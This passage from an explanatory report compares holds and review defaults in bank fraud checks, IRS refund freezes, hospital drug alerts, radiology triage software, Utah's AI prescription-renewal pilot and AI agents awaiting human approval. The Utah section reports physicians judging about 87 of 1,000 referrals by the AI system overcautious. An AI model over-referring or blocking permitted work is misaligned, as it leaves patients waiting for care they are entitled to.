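Their reply to Zhang is less satisfactory. They asked customers to accept some inconvenience and plan large transfers ahead, but did not offer compensation or say how many genuine transfers they had held. The association had already advised customers to make time-sensitive payments early, for example when buying shares, to avoid fees caused by a delay, but this is little help to someone who learns of a deadline on the day.

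### The UK's four business days

Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a payment for longer, but only if they have a reason to suspect fraud. The rule covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates, so it excludes ordinary card purchases. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out what a bank has to do.

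1. By the end of the next business day after it receives the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has used fraud or dishonesty to bring the payment about. Otherwise it can't use the longer delay.
2. By the same deadline, it must tell the payer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the payer needs to do. It may stay silent if telling the payer would be unlawful, or if it comes to suspect that the payer is involved in the fraud.
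3. It may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the receiving bank. If it concludes that the payment is genuine, it must send it immediately.
4. By the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, it must send the payment or refuse it.

If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the bank has until Friday evening to establish grounds for suspecting fraud and until the following Wednesday evening to decide. Four business days can therefore mean a wait of six calendar days, or longer if there is a bank holiday.

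Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), says that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. Most people occasionally make one, such as a deposit on a house. The bank needs facts that point to fraud, but not proof. Singapore's safeguard applies to any house deposit that is large enough, even if nothing else about it looks wrong. The British rule should therefore catch fewer honest payers, but it depends on the bank's judgement and can delay those it does catch for much longer.

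The bank must also compensate the customer for interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card bill, even if it eventually refuses the payment. It doesn't have to pay for wider losses, such as a missed investment. A buyer who loses a flat because the deposit arrived late would probably get no compensation for losing it.

These duties cost a bank little compared with what it can lose by letting a scam through. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most scam victims up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the losses covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Missing a £1,000 scam could cost the sending bank £500, while mistakenly holding a legitimate payment of the same size might cost it a few pounds in charges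 and some staff time. A bank that considered only its own costs would hold too many payments, so the requirement for reasonable grounds matters.

Firms asked the FCA what to do if they still suspected fraud after four days but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. So, unlike in Singapore, the payment is not released automatically, and someone at the bank has to decide. The FCA also confirmed that a bank may use the delay to try to dissuade the customer. This can work better than a refusal, because a customer who still believes the scammer may pay through another bank.

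If a customer pays through a separate payment app and the bank holds the payment, the shop may think the customer has cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. App providers wanted banks to notify them of delays. The FCA did not require this, but said it would consider the point in its wider policy on such apps.

### Do the holds stop fraud?

Nobody has published the figures needed to say how often either country's holds stop a scam or delay an honest payment.

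Singapore's banks say their security measures prevented S$78 million of scam losses in the first seven months of 2025, before the new safeguard started in October. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre and Five Banks Collaborate to Foil Over 300 Ongoing Scams* (2026) reports that a joint operation prevented about S$24 million of losses in January and February 2026. The operation texted more than 2,100 suspected victims. The result suggests that interrupting a scam can prevent losses, but it doesn't measure the effect of the hold. Gan Kim Yong, the minister responsible, told parliament in the February 2026 reply that a "substantial number" of flagged transactions turn out to be legitimate, but he didn't give the number.

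The banks must already know how many held payments customers cancel. That figure would be useful but hard to interpret. A victim who still believes the scammer will let the payment go through, and someone making a legitimate payment might cancel it because the deadline has passed.

Before Britain's rule began, the Electronic Money Association (2024), a trade body for payment firms, objected that the draft law gave the FCA no direction on how to monitor its effects, including those on legitimate payments. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the government's impact assessment, found the assessment satisfactory overall but noted that the government could have discussed alternatives to adding three days to the normal time limit. The choice of three days, rather than one or five, therefore has little published support.

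The FCA told firms to record the reason for each delay, how long it lasted, the value of the payment, and whether they sent or refused it. It planned to collect some of this data and later propose a permanent system. But when Frontier Economics evaluated the reimbursement rules in 2026, firms did not supply comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate.

The value of scams sent over the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower per month after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier Economics attributes at least part of this fall to the reimbursement requirement. The longer holds may have helped, but they became lawful only 23 days after reimbursement became compulsory, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Some scammers also seem to have switched to international payments, which neither rule covers.

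There is a little evidence that banks introduced holds partly to protect their own money. Six of the 12 firms that had stayed out of an earlier voluntary reimbursement scheme, and so faced the most new liability, reported new or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that had joined it. The sample is small, though, and the evaluators classified the firms' written answers themselves.

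The evidence on how holds affect honest payers is mostly anecdotal. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments at first but now resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. The financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. That is mildly reassuring, although few people would complain to the ombudsman about a three-day delay.

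Businesses may suffer more, because one held payment can leave a whole workforce without wages. "If you stop them from paying staff, they're not going to be very happy", one firm told the evaluators. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of the four-day rule. Consumers, charities and firms with fewer than ten staff can't, although a small firm may have the least cash to cover a delay.

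### Frozen tax refunds in the United States

Thieves use stolen Social Security numbers to claim tax refunds in other people's names. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks for this before it pays, and in the 2025 season it used 76 identity theft filters. *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA), describes the steps in this process.

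When a filter selects a return, the IRS generally freezes the refund and compares the return with other data. If the data confirm who filed it, the IRS releases the return without contacting the taxpayer. Otherwise it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to confirm their identity online, by phone, in person or by post. Once they do, the IRS processes the return and pays the refund, unless another check finds a problem. If the taxpayer can't confirm their identity, or says the return isn't theirs, the IRS stops processing it.

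The IRS also rechecks the frozen returns each week and releases those that now seem unlikely to involve theft, without confirming anyone's identity. It released almost 634,000 returns this way between 2023 and 2025. This is a sensible use of the waiting time because taxpayers don't have to do anything.

The three designs treat a customer who doesn't respond very differently.

| | Singapore | UK | IRS |
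|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the hold | More than half of a large account leaves within 24 hours | The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | A filter selects the tax return |
| How long it lasts | 24 hours | Up to the end of the fourth business day | Until the IRS is satisfied about the taxpayer's identity |
| If the customer does nothing | The bank sends the payment | The bank must send it or refuse it | The refund usually stays frozen |

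An honest taxpayer who never receives the letter can therefore lose the use of the refund indefinitely. The IRS has some reason to be stricter than a Singaporean bank, because a thief would willingly wait 24 hours without responding. But under the IRS rule, honest people must have an easy way to respond.

People whose tax refunds are frozen over suspected identity theft often can't reach the IRS by phone. *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) reports that the phone line for these people received about 2.4 million calls in the 2026 filing season, and staff answered 19% of them. The report comes from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers. If each call had the same 19% chance of being answered, about a third of callers would still not have reached anyone after five attempts. The IRS says most people confirm their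 identity online, so the phone line matters most to those who can't.

How long honest people wait in total is unclear. TIGTA found that the IRS processed returns within 13 days on average after taxpayers confirmed their identity, but it did not measure how long that confirmation took. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that more than a million people in the 2026 season received their refunds later than normal, after an average wait of about five and a half weeks. That group includes people whose refunds were delayed for reasons other than suspected identity theft. The IRS suspended more than 14 million returns that season for various reasons. Identity theft filters accounted for about 2.1 million of the more than 13 million returns suspended in the 2025 season (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2025).

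Some identity theft victims wait much longer, about 20 months, typically because a thief's return has got through and the IRS must correct the victim's account. More than half a million such cases were pending at the end of the 2026 season. A filter that stops the thief's return spares the victim this wait, so the 20 months should not be counted as a harm caused by the filters.

The IRS defends its filters with this argument, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose a false alarm delays an honest taxpayer by five and a half weeks, and a missed theft delays a victim by 20 months, or about 87 weeks. Freezing refunds then reduces total waiting time if more than about 6% of the selected returns are thefts, even ignoring the stolen money. The real cut-off is higher because not every theft would cause a 20-month case.

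### What $1,750 per honest taxpayer leaves out

From the start of 2024 to November 2025, the filters selected about 7.5 million returns. The IRS confirmed 329,000 of them as identity theft and protected $7.0 billion. In processing year 2024, 52% of the selected returns were legitimate, compared with 55% the year before and an average of 59% from 2018 to 2022.

Some of the other 48% may also have been legitimate. In 2024 the IRS flagged 4.4 million returns, of which about 2.4 million were legitimate, 185,000 were confirmed thefts, and about 1.8 million were not confirmed as either. Some of those 1.8 million must have come from thieves who did not reply, and others from honest people who missed the letter or gave up. The share of flags that were right could therefore have been anywhere from about 4% to nearly half.

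The IRS's fraud filters protected $4.2 billion in 2024, or $1,750 for each of the 2.4 million legitimate returns they selected. On these figures, freezing refunds was worthwhile if it did less than $1,750 of harm to the average honest taxpayer affected. The average refund is about $3,000, so to outweigh the benefit, the delay would have to do more than half as much harm as losing the refund altogether. That seems unlikely for most people, so the IRS is probably right to hold suspicious refunds in general.

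The average does not show how long each person waited or how badly they needed the money. Some of the 2.4 million had their returns released without ever receiving a letter, while others went weeks or months without money for rent or medical bills. If everyone waited five and a half weeks, the $1,750 would come to about $320 a week. A comfortable household would lose far less than that, but a family that is evicted could lose far more, and the IRS would not save any more money by making that family wait.

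The calculation also leaves out the hours people spend proving who they are, the IRS's staff time, and refunds that honest people never manage to claim. The $1,750 excludes some benefits of the filters too, because they spare identity theft victims distress and long delays and deter thieves who expect to fail. But it assumes that the IRS would have recovered none of the $4.2 billion after paying it out, which favours the filters.

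The average share of flagged returns that are legitimate is also a poor guide to whether the IRS should flag more returns or fewer. In 2024, the IRS widened its filters to catch a growing type of fraud (TIGTA redacted the details in its published report). The number of returns flagged this way rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. So about 62% of the additional returns flagged were legitimate (114,000 of 185,000), which is higher than the 50% average. The wider filters may still have been worthwhile, since fraud was rising.

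The IRS could reduce the harm by freezing fewer small refunds. If all the money protected in 2024 came from confirmed thefts, those thefts averaged about $22,700, more than seven times the average refund. A few very large claims may account for much of that. Still, releasing a small refund puts little public money at risk, and a poor family may depend on it entirely. The IRS already sets minimum dollar amounts for its filters and could raise them where the chance of theft is low.

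### Bank of America's filter

When the pandemic began, Bank of America was paying unemployment benefits for 12 US states through prepaid debit cards. Thieves stole from many of these cards, and cardholders reported the unauthorised transactions to the bank. Criminals who had obtained benefits fraudulently also filed false reports to get more money. The number of reports rose sharply in the summer of 2020.

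Until late September that year, the bank investigated reports individually. It might compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home, look at footage from a cash machine, or call the customer. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2022), on 28 September the bank began to run each report through an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a report met any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and froze the whole account. The customer could no longer use the money in it, and the bank refused new benefit payments.

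The bank had recognised that a proper decision would require someone to examine each account, but according to an internal presentation that month, this was "unmanageable" given the volume. So the bank replaced the review with the filter. No one at the bank was due to decide whether to end the freeze, although it looked like a temporary hold.

In California, customers generally had to confirm their identity with the state's unemployment agency instead. In July 2020, the agency had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 per staff member. In August it answered and resolved 1% of calls. Bank of America met agency officials dozens of times that summer but did not tell them it planned to freeze accounts. Its rejection letters did not mention the freeze, and some customers never received any notice of it.

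A mistake kept the freezes from taking effect for about two months that autumn. The bank could have used that time to investigate the flagged accounts. Instead, it froze them on about 17 December, except where it had reversed its decision or a customer had already asked it to reconsider.

People went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars. The bureau found that the bank had relied on the filter alone to deny about 188,000 reports from customers whose claims it had wrongly rejected. The bank had also applied the filter to more than 11,000 Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and had then taken the money back.

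In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Bank of America $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it $125 million. The bank was also expected to pay customers hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation, according to the bureau's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

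The bank did face fraud, and paying every claim immediately would have been expensive. But its filter didn't distinguish between suspicion that a claim was false and suspicion that the account holder wasn't entitled to her benefits, so the bank froze far more than the money in dispute. Suppose a woman with $2,000 of benefits in her account reports a theft of $300. If the bank thinks her report is false, it has a reason to withhold the $300 while it investigates, although US law may require it to credit the money provisionally if the investigation takes too long. It has no reason to freeze the $2,000 unless it also suspects that she isn't entitled to the benefits.

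In March 2021, the bank adopted a better default and began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A block also stopped all transactions, but customers could have it lifted by confirming their identity directly with the bank. The settlement forbids the bank from freezing these benefit accounts because of an automated filter alone. It still allows blocks if California cardholders can also try to verify their identity in person at a branch.

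## Clinical alerts and orders awaiting a check

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record for allergies, wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. The first reviewer is usually the doctor who placed the order, so the review may take only seconds. It takes much longer if the doctor has to reach a pharmacist, or doesn't notice that the order never went through.

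The form of the alert sets the interim default.

| Form | What the clinician has to do | Interim default |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Nothing; the warning appears in a list or beside the order | Proceed |
| Soft stop | Dismiss a pop-up | Proceed, after a pause of a few seconds |
| Near hard stop | Take a deliberately inconvenient step, such as calling the pharmacy | Halt, with an exception |
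| Hard stop | Get someone else to authorise the order, or choose another treatment | Halt, or hold if the order stays in a reviewer's queue |

Software raises so many soft stops that clinicians tend to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Hard stops are much harder to ignore, but they can keep a patient from getting a drug they need.

### The warfarin trial

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. In August 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of a near hard stop on this combination. They published the results in 2010, and *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial in detail.

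The researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians, mostly resident doctors, at two hospitals to either the new alert or the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. The alert blocked the order and described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could bypass the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second option only seven times.

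The alert changed prescribing a great deal. It appeared 194 times, and in the control group the software silently recorded 148 occasions when it would have appeared. Clinicians gave the desired response, which the researchers defined as not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57% of the displayed alerts and 13.5% of the silent ones. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

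However, the alert delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Another waited one day for warfarin, and the fourth waited three days for it. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the alert.

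The desired response was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This was a poor measure of success because it included some failures, such as when a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

The trial did not settle whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers did not measure how many bleeds it prevented. If the alert had the same effect per patient as per alert, it spared about 23 of the 52 patients concerned from taking both drugs and delayed treatment for four. On that assumption, it was worthwhile if the average delay did less than about six times as much harm as the average exposure to the combination. The board could find the delays in individual records, but nobody can identify which patients would have bled without the alert. A reviewer who relies on case reports will therefore tend to see the harm of blocking more clearly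 than its benefit.

The design of the block probably contributed to the delays. It stopped the order without putting it in anyone's queue, so no pharmacist looked at it unless the clinician called. The alert mentioned calling the pharmacy only if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. It told clinicians who wanted to start warfarin to stop the antibiotic first, which does not help a patient who needs both. Sending each blocked order straight to a pharmacist would at least have made somebody responsible for it.

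The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the clinician. Penn Medicine, which runs them, says about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* quotes Strom as saying that such alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", when there is no alternative. Strom's example was an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Delaying acne treatment does little harm compared with a birth defect, so blocking the order is clearly right.

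### Alerts that let treatment continue

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. Eleven of the studies reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in hospital. One found a rise in infections after surgery.

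The evidence is weaker than these totals suggest. Only 13 of the studies were randomised. Eight of those (62%) found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the other 56 (89%). Most of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after an alert was introduced and did not allow for seasonal changes. Only three randomised trials reported on patients' health. Two found a benefit, and the third was the warfarin trial, which the review counts as a success for prescribing but not for patients.

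The review also can't show whether blocking or warning is better, because it puts all alerts that demand a response into one category, whether or not the clinician can dismiss them.

*A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning by itself in 5,060 hospital patients whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail and who were taking drugs that might make this worse. For half of them, a pop-up suggested stopping the drugs, which continued unless a clinician acted. Within a day, clinicians had stopped at least one of the drugs for 61.1% of the alert group, compared with 55.9% of the others. Within two weeks, 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the others had got worse, needed dialysis or died, a difference that could be due to chance.

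The pop-up therefore changed treatment for about one patient in 19, while the warfarin block changed the response to more than two alerts in five. Part of the gap comes from the choice of drugs. Clinicians in the kidney trial stopped anti-inflammatory painkillers for 79% of patients without prompting, so an alert could do little to raise that rate.

The trial also covered drugs that lower blood pressure, and experts disagree about whether stopping these helps. The pop-up raised the share of patients who came off them from 62% to 71%, with no visible effect on their health. A hard stop would probably have raised the share much further, and nobody knows whether that would have been good for the patients. If the evidence behind an alert is this uncertain, the clinician should be free to dismiss it.

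Some hospitals use the term "hard stop" for something weaker, an alert that the clinician must answer but can answer in any way. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,243 such alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared when the doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor had to accept a prefilled order, postpone the alert or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts and postponed 15%. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (BPA stands for best practice advisory, the software's name for an alert).

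This design delayed the wrong step, because no dangerous order was waiting for approval and the alert held up only the appointment. In four cases, a doctor also seems to have signed a prefilled prescription by mistake.

However, many of the doctors who overrode the alert said they would measure the blood pressure again, check the chart or talk to the patient first, all sensible steps. In the trial as a whole, patients whose doctors saw the alert were more likely to get the recommended treatment or test (49.9% compared with 34.6%). A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that clinicians are ignoring a warning, because they may act on it later and elsewhere.

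### Antibiotic orders that lapse

Hospital patients often take antibiotics for longer than they need to, which encourages resistant bacteria. An automatic stop date is meant to prevent this. Treatment proceeds for a fixed number of days, and then the order expires unless a doctor renews it.

Two hospitals on the Central Coast of New South Wales introduced such a rule in 2018, together with electronic prescribing. The default limit was five days, and doctors could change it or switch it off. *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 patients treated for serious chest infections before the change with 100 treated afterwards. Antibiotic use fell by about three days of therapy per patient, a measure that counts two antibiotics on the same day as two days. The time patients spent on any antibiotic fell by about two days.

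For 34 of the later patients, at least one order reached its stop date. Doctors then deliberately ended treatment for 12 of them, switched 10 from a drip to tablets, and continued treatment for another 10. The other two patients missed doses their doctors had intended, one for 24 hours and one for 48. The records showed no resulting harm. Low weekend staffing and a computer failure that sent staff back to paper charts for a time contributed to the missed doses.

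The stop date probably doesn't explain the whole reduction. A fall of three days per patient is about 300 days across 100 patients. If the whole reduction came from the 34 patients whose orders reached a stop date, they would have had to average about nine fewer days of therapy each. A visible date may have prompted some doctors to stop earlier, but electronic prescribing also changed how they ordered drugs. The later group also included fewer patients who needed intensive care (10 compared with 20).

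The rule still seems good for these infections. Galimam and colleagues cite studies in which three to five days of antibiotics worked about as well as longer courses, so losing the sixth day by accident probably does a patient little harm. The same rule would be dangerous for a drug that prevents seizures, because the patient needs every dose and may show no sign of trouble before a seizure.

The hospitals could also keep the benefit while reducing the risk. Galimam and colleagues suggest that the software should prompt the team to review an order before it lapses, especially at a weekend. Moving weekend stop dates to Monday would be even simpler, but it would add a day or two of antibiotics. Galimam and colleagues also worry that doctors will begin to renew lapsed orders without reviewing them. Treatment would then continue as if there were no stop date, except that doctors would have more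 work and patients would occasionally miss a dose.

### The pharmacist's check and the emergency override

In many hospitals, a pharmacist checks each new drug order before the patient gets the first dose. Wards often keep their drugs in electronic cabinets, which release a drug only after the pharmacist has approved the order. This hold avoids the main weakness of the warfarin alert because the order reaches the pharmacist without a phone call.

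The cabinets also have an emergency override that lets a nurse take a drug before the pharmacist has approved it. The pharmacist reviews the order afterwards, so the override changes the default from hold to proceed. If the pharmacist usually takes 30 minutes, a patient starting a cholesterol tablet loses nothing by waiting, but one with a severe allergic reaction could die without adrenaline.

In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee used the override to fetch a sedative for a patient who was anxious about a scan. The nurse mistakenly took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and the patient died. The patient's anxiety was not an emergency, and the override let the nurse take a drug that nobody had ordered.

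A hospital can reduce this risk by choosing which drugs the override releases on each ward. Adrenaline should be available everywhere, because patients who need it can't wait and staff use it often enough to know it. Paralysing drugs should be available by override only where staff are ready to take over the patient's breathing, such as in an operating theatre.

Another option is partial action, where the patient gets the first dose at once and later doses wait for the pharmacist's check. This works well for an antibiotic against a severe infection, because the first dose is the urgent one. A single dose of the wrong antibiotic seldom does lasting harm, but partial action doesn't work for drugs that can kill in one dose.

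### Reordering a radiologist's reading list

Some software changes how long each patient waits without blocking or approving anything. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 programs that check scans for urgent conditions and move suspicious ones up the radiologist's list, but the radiologist still reads every scan.

In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA (2025) use queueing theory to work out which patients wait less and which wait longer. In their simplest example, one radiologist reads brain scans. Software checks one type of scan for a blocked large artery, which causes a stroke. No software checks for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that shows up in another type of scan.

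They assume a scan takes 30 minutes to read. The software catches 92% of blocked arteries and wrongly flags 9% of the other scans it examines. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and finishes each scan before turning to a flagged one, these figures imply the following average waits.

| Patient | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery that the software flags | 120 minutes | 25 minutes |
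| Blocked artery that the software misses | 120 minutes | 126 minutes |
| Subdural haemorrhage | 120 minutes | 126 minutes |

Reordering a queue doesn't change the average wait, which here stays at 120 minutes across all patients. Every 100 scans include about four blocked arteries and 15 haemorrhages. The software shortens the total wait for patients with blocked arteries by about 330 minutes and lengthens it for those with haemorrhages by about 85 minutes. Among these two groups, reordering therefore does more good than harm unless a minute's delay harms a patient with a haemorrhage nearly four times as much as one with a blocked artery.

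The result depends on how readily the software flags a scan. In the simulations, patients with blocked arteries saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the other scans it examined. Patients with haemorrhages then waited up to 15 minutes longer. With more false alarms, patients with blocked arteries saved less time because they shared the front of the list with more people who were healthy. The extra wait for patients with haemorrhages rose to about 50 minutes.

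The benefit also depends on how busy the radiologist is. If the radiologist is busy only half the time, the average wait without software is 30 minutes, and a flag shortens it by about 15. An FDA poster concludes that such software is most effective in busy, short-staffed clinics. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) reports that the time saved in practice varies with how radiologists organise their work.

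A hospital that buys software for one condition should check what happens to patients with other urgent conditions. Adding a second program for haemorrhages would help patients who have them but push the remaining patients further back in the queue. Mastrianni and colleagues tested ranking the flags by urgency, so that the radiologist reads suspected blocked arteries before suspected haemorrhages. This generally saved more time for the most urgent patients but caused longer delays for others with time-sensitive conditions.

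### Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

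The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how an automated system renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label, and the system checks a national database for a more recent prescription. If it can't match the person or the prescription, it refuses the request and gives the patient an email address for technical support. Otherwise it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

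The system also checks whether the drug might be unsafe for the patient, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). If it finds a medical reason for caution, such as the need for a new laboratory test, it sends the case to a physician.

The default for renewals the system recommends will change during the pilot. For the first 250 patients, each renewal is held back from the pharmacy until a physician reviews it. For the next 1,000, the renewal goes ahead and a physician reviews it afterwards, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. Seven months after the partnership began, the pilot was still in its first phase.

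The state has published results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

- The system recommended renewal in 720. The reviewing physician agreed in about 655 and wanted more information in about 65. A second physician looked at those 65 and was satisfied in all but about 22.
- The system sent the other 280 to a physician as unsuitable for automatic renewal. The physician thought this overcautious in about 87.

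Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments on a small sample, and the state has begun an independent review. If the figures hold up, letting the recommended renewals proceed would send out about 3% of them against the judgment of two doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. It also gives Doctronic's ratings of the early disagreements, which ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

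Whether 3% is acceptable depends on how a hold affects the patient, which depends on how many tablets are left. A patient who asks for a renewal two weeks early loses nothing by waiting three days for a doctor, but one who took the last antidepressant yesterday may have withdrawal symptoms by then. The system could therefore hold the early requests and release the late ones. The monthly figures that the agreement requires from Doctronic include how many renewals the system accepted and denied and how often physicians agreed, but not how long patients waited or whether they ran out.

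A partial action, such as a week's supply, would suit the patients who have run out. It would cover most reviews and limit exposure to an unsuitable drug to one week instead of up to three months. The agreement doesn't allow this, because its shortest renewal is 30 days.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people who keep refilling without that reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board asked the state to suspend its AI prescribing pilot. The American College of Physicians also opposes letting AI approve renewals unless a physician reviews them at the time.

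The board is right that a renewal can be a chance to notice a problem. But Doctronic's proposal points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the AI does not always replace a careful reassessment. A stronger objection is that reviewing afterwards works only if someone can still act. Once the patient has a 90-day supply, a physician who disagrees has to reach the patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic updates the shared database but doesn't alert the doctor who first prescribed the drug, so that doctor may not know about the renewal.

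*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies had pilots of this kind in Utah by October. One of them, Legion, renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must immediately pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. Holding the renewal is not a safe default by itself for a suicidal patient, because the patient needs to talk to someone within minutes and suddenly stopping an antidepressant could make things worse. The rule for these cases should state how soon a clinician will respond and whether the patient keeps getting the drug until then.

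### When to block and when to warn

Blocking an order is best when the flag is nearly always right, the harm would be severe, and the patient can safely go without the drug until someone decides. Isotretinoin in pregnancy meets all three conditions. Hospitals should keep such blocks rare, since even the warfarin alert lost some of its effect within months.

A dismissible warning is better when the right decision depends on information that the clinician has but isn't in the software. Some doctors in the blood pressure study overrode the alert because the patient had once had a dangerous reaction to the recommended drug, or had normal readings at home. A warning is also better if experts disagree about the advice, or if the patient could quickly get worse without treatment.

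Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole falls between these cases. The combination can cause bleeding, but some patients need both drugs, and a three-day delay can be serious. The bleeding risk usually builds up over several days, so a single day on both drugs adds little risk for most patients. A reasonable default would be to release one day's doses, send the order automatically to a pharmacist, and require a decision before the next day's doses. Patients who are already bleeding, or whose blood clots too slowly, would need a stricter rule.

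That default requires a pharmacist on duty every day, including weekends. A hospital that can't provide one should use a warning for any drug a patient can't safely go without. If the software does block an order, it should keep showing the clinician that the patient has not received the drug.

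## AI agents waiting for approval in the middle of a task

Someone who gives an AI agent a long task may be asleep when the agent reaches a step that needs approval, whereas a doctor who gets an alert is already at the computer.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as operating other software, breaking a goal into smaller tasks, taking most steps without asking, and changing their plans based on the results. A customer service agent might look up an order, issue a refund and schedule a call.

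*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers about 86 deployed systems and found that in 2025, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. But 15 of the 20 systems it studied in detail could work in the background, some overnight. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and projects lasting several days by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

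If an agent working overnight asks for approval at midnight and the user next looks at 8 a.m., it may lose eight hours waiting for one answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a user who has to keep approving actions can't "kick off a large task and walk away".

### From request to resumption

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to tidy the customer database and prepare a newsletter. Partway through, the agent is about to delete 3,000 records that look like duplicates, but the owner's settings require approval for that.

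1. **Propose.** The agent states exactly what it wants to do. In Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program from a company whose software keeps long tasks running through crashes, a language model proposes an action and the program pauses if the action is risky.
2. **Save.** The software stores the request and the state of the task. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises developers to save the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences before they notify anyone. Otherwise the reviewer may open the message and find nothing to judge by.
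3. **Notify.** The software sends an email or a chat message, or shows a prompt. Claude Code can trigger an alert when a background session starts to wait, but Anthropic notes that this works only while the program's agent view is open. A user who has closed it may not learn of the request until they come back.
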